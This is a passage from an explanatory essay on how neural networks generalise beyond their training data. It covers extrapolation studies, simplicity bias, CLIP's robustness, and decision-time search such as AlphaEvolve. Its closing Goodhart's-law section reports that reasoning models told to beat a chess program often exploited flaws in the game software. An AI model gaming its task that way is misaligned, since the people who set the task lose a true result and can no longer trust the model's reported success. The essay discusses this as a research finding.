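Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that training doesn't produce useful kinks outside the range of the data, though a network could have them in principle. They proved that, for very wide two-layer networks trained with squared-error loss, the slope settles to a constant along any straight line out from the origin. The difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof needs idealised conditions, but in experiments with different depths, widths and step sizes, the outputs became almost perfectly straight as soon as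 the inputs left the training range. The networks failed to extend quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

They did well when the right answer was a straight-line function, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. With two features, four examples are enough in theory, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes. The two-feature model described earlier had a straight-line rule to learn, but its training inputs all lay in one direction, (1, 3). As an example of incomplete coverage, Xu and colleagues describe a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of animal and background are missing.

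The researchers also got correct answers far from the training data by building the right shape into the network. When they replaced the ReLU with a unit that squares its input, a two-layer network extended a quadratic function correctly. A four-layer network did not, because squaring repeatedly gives higher powers. The same idea explains why some networks that work on graphs (sets of points joined by links) can find shortest paths in graphs much larger than those in training. At each point, the calculation adds each link's length to a distance already found and takes the smallest result. If the designer builds in the step that takes the minimum, the network only has to learn addition, which is a straight-line function.

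So Marcus seems to be right that these networks, at least, need something extra, but the addition can be small and built into the network if the designer knows the form of the answer.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

A blurred or rotated photograph can be unfamiliar without having larger pixel values than the training photographs, so the straight-line result does not describe it very well. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied inputs of this sort, which have many features, and found that the outputs often drifted towards one fixed value as the inputs became less like the training data.

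That value was usually close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average cost if the network had to ignore its input:

c* = the value of c that minimises the average of cost(c, yᵢ) over the training answers yᵢ

For squared error, c* is the average of the training answers. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 5% of the supermarket's training photographs showed oranges, the till's output for a very strange picture would drift towards a 5% probability of an orange, and towards each other item's share of the photographs.

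Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, using three cost functions and several types of network. They measured how unfamiliar a new set of inputs was by using a classifier to distinguish it from the training data, a method similar to how engineers estimate the divergence in the Ben-David bound. They tested sketches on networks trained on ordinary photographs, skin lesions from patients in another country on networks trained on skin lesions, and reviews by other customers on networks trained on product reviews. In general, the easier the new inputs were to distinguish from the training data, the closer the networks' outputs came to the constant.

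Training tunes each layer's weights to a fairly narrow set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so the numbers it produces shrink from layer to layer. The remaining signal is mostly the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and the network's output from these constants alone is close to c*.

There were exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant, because the altered digits produced larger numbers inside the network. Another network estimated ages from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

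This drift can be useful if the constant is a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues gave a system +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained a network to predict the reward for each choice. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining is therefore the best choice when the predictions drift to these averages, and the system abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

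The designer must still choose the penalties with caution in mind, and the input has to look unfamiliar to the network. The half-eaten apple might cause no drift, since it may look ordinary on camera.

### Moving and rotating coloured shapes

Kang and colleagues varied how strange an input looked. Another kind of test combines familiar parts in a way that training left out. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built one in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, using ARC-style pictures of a coloured shape on a black canvas. The network receives a picture and a single bit that specifies an action, and must draw the result. In the Translate version, the action moves the shape a few pixels in one of two directions. In the Rotate version, it turns the shape by 90 or 180 degrees.

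Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations. Training used one combination and the three that differ from it in a single property. The nearer test used the three that differ from that first combination in two properties, and the farther test used the one that differs from it in all three. Every shape, colour and action in the tests had therefore appeared in training.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis tried three standard designs: a plain layered network, a convolutional network (the classic design for images) and a transformer. All three did well on new pictures of the training combinations. On the nearer Translate test, the transformer got about 40% of the pictures completely right, and the other two got at most 10%. On the farther test, none got any pictures completely right.

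When the convolutional network made mistakes on the nearer test, it usually drew the right object but moved it the wrong way, in the direction it had seen that object move during training. It had learned the appearance and the movement together. The training data allowed this because one of the two actions appeared with only one kind of object. The failure is therefore also a case of underspecification, and does not prove that the networks were incapable of representing the intended rule.

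Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also designed two networks that produce a picture by copying pixels from the input. One chooses a column first and then a row within it, which biases it towards moving whole rows and columns together. This network got every picture right on the farther Translate test, which could be taken to show that it had learned what an object is and what moving one means.

Its results on Rotate suggest otherwise. The same design and all the others failed there, although both special networks solved part of the nearer test. The researchers also traced where each output pixel came from and found that the network was shuffling rows and columns without treating the object as a unit. Copying rows and columns is a good way to shift a shape, and the designers had deliberately built in that bias.

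A user who only needed to shift shapes could rely on the perfect score, but it was poor evidence about any other task. The networks were small, with four to seven million parameters, and the team tried few training settings, so we can infer little from the experiment about what a large model with broad training would do. However, a large model's high score on one out-of-distribution test may also come from a bias that suits that test.

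### What counts as interpolation

People often summarise the pessimistic view by saying that networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) objected in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, under the usual definition, networks almost never interpolate.

By that definition, a new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training inputs. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An input in the hull must at least lie between the lowest and highest training values on every feature. With 1,000 training examples, the chance that a new value falls outside this range on one feature is 2 in 1,001. If a picture had 3,000 independent features, the chance of falling within the range on all of them would be (1 − 2/1001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%, and the chance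 of being in the hull would be lower.

Real pixels are not independent, but the problem remains. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d before new points are likely to fall in the hull. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples. They also checked the numbers that a trained image network computes internally. With ten of these numbers, at least 90% of test images were in the hull on all three datasets. With thirty, only 14%, 0% and 1% were.

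Networks do well on test images that lie outside the hull, so lying outside it cannot be why they fail. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but thinks the hull should be examined in a different space. He took the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image networks and trained a second network to compress them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy, and most test images did lie in the hull in that compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to lie between others when they don't, so this result doesn't entirely settle the question.

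Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that whether an image was in the hull mattered less than how close it was to some training example, especially in the better networks. That is nearer to what Marcus and Chollet meant. But closeness in the compressed space depends on what the network has learned, so anyone can explain a success afterwards by saying that the case was close. A fair test therefore has to define what counts as new before anyone sees the results.

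### Recognising objects in new orientations

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to identify individual objects in computer-generated pictures of aeroplanes, cars and abstract block shapes. Each experiment used 50 objects. The training pictures showed some objects from every angle and the rest only within a narrow range of angles. The test showed the second group at the angles left out of training. Guessing would be right 2% of the time if all 50 objects were equally likely.

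The networks recognised many of these objects well above chance, mostly when the new view looked like a familiar picture turned on the page or was only a slight tilt away from a familiar view. Sometimes a matching silhouette was enough, as when a network that had seen an aeroplane only from the front recognised it from behind. At the remaining angles, accuracy was at or below chance. A simple formula based on these similarities predicted the pattern with a correlation above 0.8, and the pattern appeared in all four network designs.

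Performance improved as the number of objects seen from every angle rose from 10 to 40, with the total number of pictures unchanged. Cooper and colleagues suggest that units learn to detect a feature, such as a type of wing, at many angles on the fully seen objects, and then respond to the same feature on the other objects. Some of the benefit carried over even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were block shapes.

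The networks correctly recognised objects from views withheld during training, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the pessimistic view. A weaker version fits the results quite well, because the networks generalised to some kinds of change and not to others. People can recognise objects at angles where these networks could not. The networks were fairly small, but doubling the number of pictures did not change the pattern. Adding more varied objects helped, but mainly with pictures rotated in the plane of the page.

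## The view that broad data and a preference for simple rules are enough

More varied training pictures helped networks recognise rotated objects, and optimists expect varied data to help generally. They accept that many rules fit any set of examples, but they think training strongly favours the simple ones. They argue that if the examples are varied enough, the simplest rule that fits them all will usually be the intended one, and few later cases will be unlike anything in training.

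### A soft preference for simple rules

A traditional way to prevent overfitting is to limit the rules a model can compute, for example by fitting only straight lines or parabolas. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, instead recommends letting the model compute almost any rule, with a preference for simple ones among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

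Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, up to x¹⁵ in one experiment. The loss includes a penalty of γʲ·wⱼ² for each weight, where j is the power of x and γ is greater than 1. If γ = 2, the penalty multiplies the square of the weight on x by 2 and the square of the weight on x¹⁵ by 32,768. When the data lie on a straight line, many such polynomials pass through every point, but the line has the smallest penalty. When the data follow a more complicated curve, the model uses the higher powers because a poor fit would increase the loss more than the penalty does. Wilson compared this model with a parabola and with an unpenalised polynomial of the same order on three problems, and it did at least as well as both for every amount of data.

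This helps to explain why networks that can memorise completely random labels still generalise well when the labels are real, which had puzzled many researchers. Wilson's penalised polynomial can likewise fit pure noise exactly, but it fits a simple curve when the data follow one.

Larger networks often have a stronger preference for simple rules. According to Wilson, they can take up less memory than smaller networks when both are compressed after training. The reason is still unknown, but one suggestion is that simple rules correspond to a much larger share of the possible weight settings than complex rules do. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Gradient descent therefore can't be the only source of the preference.

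### Random networks already favour simple rules

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, looked for a preference for simple rules in untrained networks. Their network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a rule is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The network could compute almost all of them.

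They set the network's weights at random, recorded which rule it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. Some rules came up again and again, though repeats would almost never occur if all rules were equally likely. The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different rules span 39 orders of magnitude. All the frequent rules were simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten their lists of answers.

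This doesn't yet show that a bias towards simple rules makes trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether it does by varying the strength of the bias. They used the same seven inputs but a deeper network with S-shaped units in place of ReLUs. In such a network, the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out, so they compared a spread of 1 with a spread of 8.

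1. They chose a target rule, which could be simple or complex.
2. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right.
3. They tested it on the other 64, and repeated the process from 1,000 random starts.

About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules agree with the target on the training half. A learner that picked one of these at random got half the test answers right, which is no better than guessing. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

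The weakly biased network still favoured simple rules heavily, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. It generalised poorly because complex rules are so numerous, with roughly 2ᴷ rules having a description K bits long. In the strongly biased network, the probability of any one of these rules falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so each level of complexity has about the same total probability. The examples can then determine how complex the learned rule is. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the rules of 100 bits would together be about 500 times as likely as the rules of 10 bits, and the network would usually learn a rule that was too complex.

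Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity made more errors, and the difference shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels. They regard this bias as one of many in networks, and set out to explain why networks generalise at all, not why one design does better than another.

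### A guarantee based on the length of the rule

If a rule has a short description and fits many examples, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. Suppose someone fixes a code for writing down rules before seeing the data, in which no description is the beginning of another. Let n be the number of training examples and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that gets all the training examples right satisfies

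error ≤ (bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

In the proof, a rule with true error e gets all n random examples right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). For a rule of b bits whose error exceeds the bound, this probability is less than δ × 2⁻ᵇ. The values of 2⁻ᵇ add up to at most 1 over all the rules in such a code, so the chance that at least one rule with error above the bound fits all the examples is at most δ.

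For a 1,000-bit rule, with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the error is at most (693.1 + 4.6)/100,000, or about 0.7%. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.71%.

For rules that make some mistakes in training, Wilson gives a version of the bound that adds √((bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)) to the training error. In the example, this adds about 6 percentage points. Neither formula contains the number of weights, so a large network can still have a useful guarantee if its description is short. A network that fills one megabyte, or 8 million bits, would have a bound of about 5,500% in the first formula, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Researchers therefore compress trained networks as far as they can before calculating the bound. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters whose error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, with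 at least 95% probability, compared with 90% for guessing.

The guarantee covers only the training distribution, because the proof depends on the examples being drawn from it. "Diagnose cancer if there is ink" is a very short rule. If it fitted 100,000 photographs from one hospital, it would have a stronger guarantee there than a longer rule based on the mole. That guarantee would not apply at a clinic where nobody uses ink.

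### When simplicity helps outside the training distribution

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, set out conditions under which a preference for simple rules leads to the right answers in a new setting as well. They analyse a learner that minimises the average cost plus a penalty for complexity, and the main assumptions are these:

- The relation between inputs and answers stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes.
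- The model can express the true rule.
- Of all the rules with the lowest cost on the training distribution, the true one is the simplest by a measure chosen beforehand, such as the sum of the squared weights.

If every wrong rule is more complex than the true one by at least a fixed gap, the extra loss in the new setting shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the gap quadruples one term of the bound on this loss, so a narrow gap makes learning harder. Without a fixed gap, the loss shrinks only slightly more slowly, provided that rules almost as simple as the true one also have almost the same parameters. The proofs are for models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't apply directly to the largest networks.

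Ge and colleagues developed the theory after an experiment with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The model learned to draw circles that were large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background. Training covered four of the eight combinations, and the model drew the other four correctly. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis left out combinations in the same pattern, and all three of their standard networks failed completely on the one farthest from the training examples in the Translate test. A likely reason is that the circle model received the three properties as three separate bits, while the other networks had to work out shape and colour from pixels.

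In a second experiment, Ge and colleagues trained small networks to return their input unchanged near four corners of a cube. A network trained only on these inputs also returned its input unchanged near the other four corners. The researchers then trained other networks to behave correctly near the first four corners and wrongly near the rest, and these needed larger weights. This supports the third assumption, but the researchers made up the wrong rules, using random, swapped or flipped answers, and none was a shortcut that reduced the computation the network needed.

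The opening two-feature example violates the third assumption, because the squared weights sum to 1 for the intended rule and only 0.1 for the wrong one. So the theory shows what follows if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits. Whether it is the simplest depends on the task and on how simplicity is measured.

### How the preferred rule changes with more data

The simplest rule may not fit perfectly, in which case a learner has to trade simplicity against accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a problem of sending the training answers to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then spends some bits on each example to correct the rule's predictions. The total is

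bits for the rule + n × bits per example

In their experiments, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5. It can use the shape of the digit, its colour, or a small watermark at the edge of the picture. Colour is easy to learn but only loosely related to the answer. The watermark can be very informative, but the network has to memorise many different patterns to use it. Only the shape remains reliable when the pictures come from a different source.

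Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example, the shape rule 1,000 and 0.2, and the watermark rule 10,000 and 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes:

| Training examples | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 201,000 | 110,000 |

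The shape rule gives the shortest message only between 3,000 and 90,000 examples. With fewer examples the learner uses the colour, and with more it uses the watermark, so more data can make the learned rule worse on a new source.

Marty and colleagues tested the two changes separately, colour against shape and shape against watermark. They estimated the length of a rule from how much data a network needed to learn it, and predicted the number of examples at which networks would switch. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, often using two features at once for a while. The features were much easier to separate than those in ordinary photographs, which the researchers name as a limitation.

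Their account also gives a reason to prefer varied data to more data of the same kind. If pictures from additional sources weakened the link between colour and answer, so that the colour rule needed 0.8 bits per example instead of 0.5, the network would switch to the shape rule after 1,500 examples instead of 3,000. Earlier training on other data could help too, because a network that has already learned about shapes needs fewer bits to describe a rule that uses them.

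### Tasks on which the preference does harm

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which networks do better with a weaker preference for simple rules. Because this preference depends heavily on the ReLU, they ran a computer search for a replacement that improved generalisation on each dataset. For image classification, the search found almost nothing better, and when it started from the ReLU it produced a smooth version that many networks already use.

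The replacements helped a lot on other tasks. Standard networks often learn less well from tables of data than decision trees, which make a series of yes-or-no splits. In such tables, a small change in the input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, networks with the replacement units matched decision trees. On 22 arithmetic-style tasks like those used to study grokking, a single replacement unit raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. For addition modulo 27, training was about ten times as fast, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared.

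These networks failed at addition on a clock face, which has a very short description in mathematics but is complex for a network built from ReLUs, much as "green" is complex for someone who grew up with "grue". Teney and colleagues also found that the usual bias can encourage shortcuts, although they accept that it works very well on average.

### Accuracy on the line and the breadth of CLIP's data

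The optimistic view also relies on broad training data. A till trained on photographs from many shops, in every season, would face far fewer unfamiliar cases than one trained in a single shop over one summer.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on ordinary held-out data with their accuracy on data from a different source. On a suitably scaled graph with one point per model, the points often lay close to a straight line, whatever the models' design, amount of training data or length of training. The pattern held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for satellite images and wildlife photographs from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the differences between data sources arise in real use. The relationship was weaker for some artificially damaged images and for the tissue samples in WILDS.

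This finding is compatible with the result for the 50 copies of ResNet-50, which tied on held-out photographs but differed on stress tests. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality. The line is a good guide for such models, but it cannot distinguish copies that tie. The stress tests also included artificially damaged images, for which the pattern is less dependable.

A model can lie on the line and still lose a lot of accuracy in the new setting. *Effective robustness* is how far a model's accuracy in that setting exceeds what the line predicts. If models with 75% held-out accuracy usually get 60% on the new data, a model with the same held-out accuracy that gets 70% has an effective robustness of 10 points.

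CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of pictures and their captions, was well above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) tested it on seven datasets with natural shifts, such as sketches of familiar objects. ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's held-out photographs. CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

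Later work traced CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that adding more data from the same distribution does not raise effective robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) therefore compared individual sources of training data and their combinations. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) recounts that networks trained on similarly varied images without captions were as robust as CLIP, so the language was not essential.

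The preference for simple rules still matters in models of this kind. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted its strength in CLIP models, then trained them further on particular tasks. They measured this preference by how strongly a model responds to gradual changes across a picture compared with fine detail. Models with a stronger preference did better on out-of-distribution tests, including the wildlife photographs, but those with a weaker one were better at resisting images altered to fool them.

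It is less clear how much of CLIP's success involved new cases. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found pictures in a sample of CLIP's training data that closely resembled the test pictures, and concluded that this overlap had helped its scores. CLIP's advantage also did not carry over to other robustness tests. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found it sensitive to random speckle, and suggests that such noise was rare in its training data. This is what one would expect if broad data works by making cases familiar. Collecting the relevant cases should therefore help, but CLIP's scores are weak evidence about cases that nobody has collected.

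### Where the line breaks

The straight-line pattern can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to make the correlation negative, so that the models with the best held-out accuracy do worst in the new setting. A model may use the nuisance features to fit the noise, and this has little effect until those features change. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of misleading predictions of this kind when data tables are converted into text representations that nobody has curated.

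The loss can also become a poor guide to accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training and measured its perplexity, a form of the loss in which lower is better. On in-distribution data, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better answers. Out of distribution, the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident, including when it was wrong.

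*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on increasingly distorted images. The models were usually more accurate than people on nearly ordinary pictures, and their accuracy fell as the pictures became stranger, broadly as people's did. But on moderately distorted pictures, people agreed with each other about which ones were hard more than the models agreed with people. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will do badly on the same scans as its doctors. The hospital also needs some scans with known diagnoses from each new machine to check whether the model with the best test score is still the best on that machine.

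## The view that new cases can be solved by searching when they arise

"Optimisation" can mean two kinds of search. During training, a computer searches for parameters that give a low loss on past examples. After training, a system can search for an answer to the case at hand by generating candidates and comparing them. This second kind is decision-time search, and the procedure that scores or accepts the candidates is the checker. People who hold this view accept that a fixed rule may fail on a new case, and rely on decision-time search to handle the case when it does.

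Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. A network trained on other products may have no useful rule for this one, but a computer that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on will reach 89 × 97 after 88 divisions, even if no one has factored 8,633 before. Most interesting problems have far too many candidates to try them all, so a trained network is used to choose which ones to try, and its choices only have to be right occasionally.

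### Repeated sampling and the checker

The simplest method is to give a model the same problem many times, with some randomness in its answers, and use a checker to choose among them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of including a right answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Even when the attempts include a right answer, the checker still has to identify it. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 300 attempts, it would accept on average 3 right answers and about 3 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. With 3,000 attempts it would accept about 30 of each, so more sampling doesn't improve that share. If p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p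 + (1 − p)·f).

| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |

Right attempts are likely to be rarest on the most unfamiliar problems, so those problems need the strictest checkers.

The 95% figure also assumes that the model is equally likely to solve every problem. A model with an average success rate of 1% might instead always solve one problem in 100 and never solve the others, in which case 300 attempts would be no better than one. Real models fall somewhere in between. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained small language models to turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into lists of actions, and tested them on commands that needed longer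 lists than any in training. One model got 11% right at the first attempt. With an equal chance on every command, it would have solved 69% within ten attempts, but it solved only 24%.

### Trees, programs and temporary training

Tree search builds an answer step by step and concentrates on the most promising partial answers. Ten steps with five options each give about 9.8 million possible complete answers. A system that keeps only the three best partial answers after each step scores just 140 partial answers. This reduction is useful only if the system scores unfinished answers accurately. A chess program that only counts pieces may discard a winning sacrifice because the win comes a few moves later.

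In program search, the system looks for a short program that reproduces some worked examples, then runs it on the new input. This suits the ARC puzzles, which provide such examples. A program that squares its input is right at 10 as well as at 1, unlike the ReLU network that continued the curve as a straight line. However, several programs can fit the same examples. Programs that double a number, square it or add two to it all turn 2 into 4, and another example, such as 3 becoming 9, is needed to tell them apart.

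A system can also update its weights for the case at hand. The two-feature model with weights (0.1, 0.3) returned −0.8 for the input (1, −3), although the right answer was 1. Suppose a user needs the answer for (2, −6) and can supply (1, −3) as a solved example. The computer copies the model and runs gradient descent on that example until the copy's weights settle at (0.28, −0.24). The copy then correctly returns 0.56 + 1.44 = 2 for (2, −6). But for (1, 3), which the original model answered correctly, the copy returns −0.44 instead of 1. The system should therefore discard the copy afterwards or include some old examples in the update.

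Current reasoning models write out long working, which can include several attempts and corrections, before they answer. Developers improve this working with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Fu and Liu used a common version that compares eight answers to the same problem. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their scores are all the same, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

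This training raised first-attempt accuracy on the longer commands from 11% to 24% in Fu and Liu's best version, which also gave credit for partly correct answers. Success within ten attempts rose only from 23.8% to 24.4%. The training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give on its first attempt the right answers it could already produce occasionally. A search then needs fewer attempts but solves few additional commands, though larger models trained on harder problems may gain more.

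### How AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices

AlphaEvolve is a program-search system from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its main loop:

1. A person supplies a simple starting program and a checker, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and scores the result.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
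3. A language model proposes a change to one of the programs.
4. The checker runs the changed program, starting with easy tests so that it can reject bad candidates cheaply.
5. The system stores the new program with its score and returns to step 2.

The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If each 4 × 4 matrix is split into four 2 × 2 blocks, his method can be used once on the blocks and again to multiply the blocks themselves, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. The reduction is greater for larger matrices, because they can be split into blocks repeatedly. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the count falls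 from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million).

Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables, with one multiplication for each simple table. The starting program searched for such sums by gradient descent. AlphaEvolve improved that program through 15 successive changes, including to its loss function, its starting values and the random noise it added. The checker rounded the entries to whole or half numbers to test the result exactly. Gradient descent was part of a decision-time search here because it lowered a loss defined by the problem at hand and used no past examples.

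Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned the value of the result soon after its announcement. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he pointed out that the method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method's 48 multiplications could require as many as 144 ordinary ones. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) solved this problem by rewriting the method to use only fractions, still with 48 multiplications. This work is also good outside evidence that the method is correct. Novikov and colleagues' claim to be first is less secure, because Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

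In addition to matrix problems, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Davis was unsure how much this would interest mathematicians, since the proven upper limit is 868.

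Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao, but the test was only partly independent because one member had worked on AlphaEvolve. They found that it excelled at constructions that were within reach of known ideas but that nobody had had time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

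The results don't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. Repeated sampling alone doesn't produce the results either. They were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues switched off the feedback loop and gave the language model the same starting program every time. They were also worse with only a small language model, so decision-time search still relies on what the model learned in training.

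People also contributed a lot. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property. Without hints, it got stuck at sets larger than the best known ones. When the researchers told it only that a certain smaller size was possible, it soon found much better sets and eventually reached that size. The researchers could usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

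### Goodhart's law

The main objection to this view is that a search can find errors in the score as easily as good answers. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose a system generates candidate answers and picks the one a checker scores highest. The checker normally gives scores from 0 to 10, but one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug and scores 100. With ten candidates, there is a 1% chance that the system picks an answer that triggered the bug. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. Beyond a certain point, therefore, more searching makes the chosen answer worse while raising its score.

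*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses recent theorems to describe when this happens. The outcome depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common among the candidates' true values or among the errors in their scores (score minus true value).

- If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score still usually indicates a good candidate (benign Goodhart).
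- With more frequent extreme errors, the correlation between M and G among the top candidates falls towards zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing (weak Goodhart).
- If extreme errors are more frequent still, the correlation becomes negative, and further optimisation lowers the expected true value (strong Goodhart).

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which of these applies to a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down G for something as vague as human preferences. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation. The theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, so treating strong Goodhart as the default is a judgement.

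Their formal argument is about training, where the candidates are parameter settings, but the same reasoning applies to candidate answers. One of their examples comes from decision time. Researchers told reasoning models to win against a strong chess program, and the models often exploited flaws in the software that ran the game.

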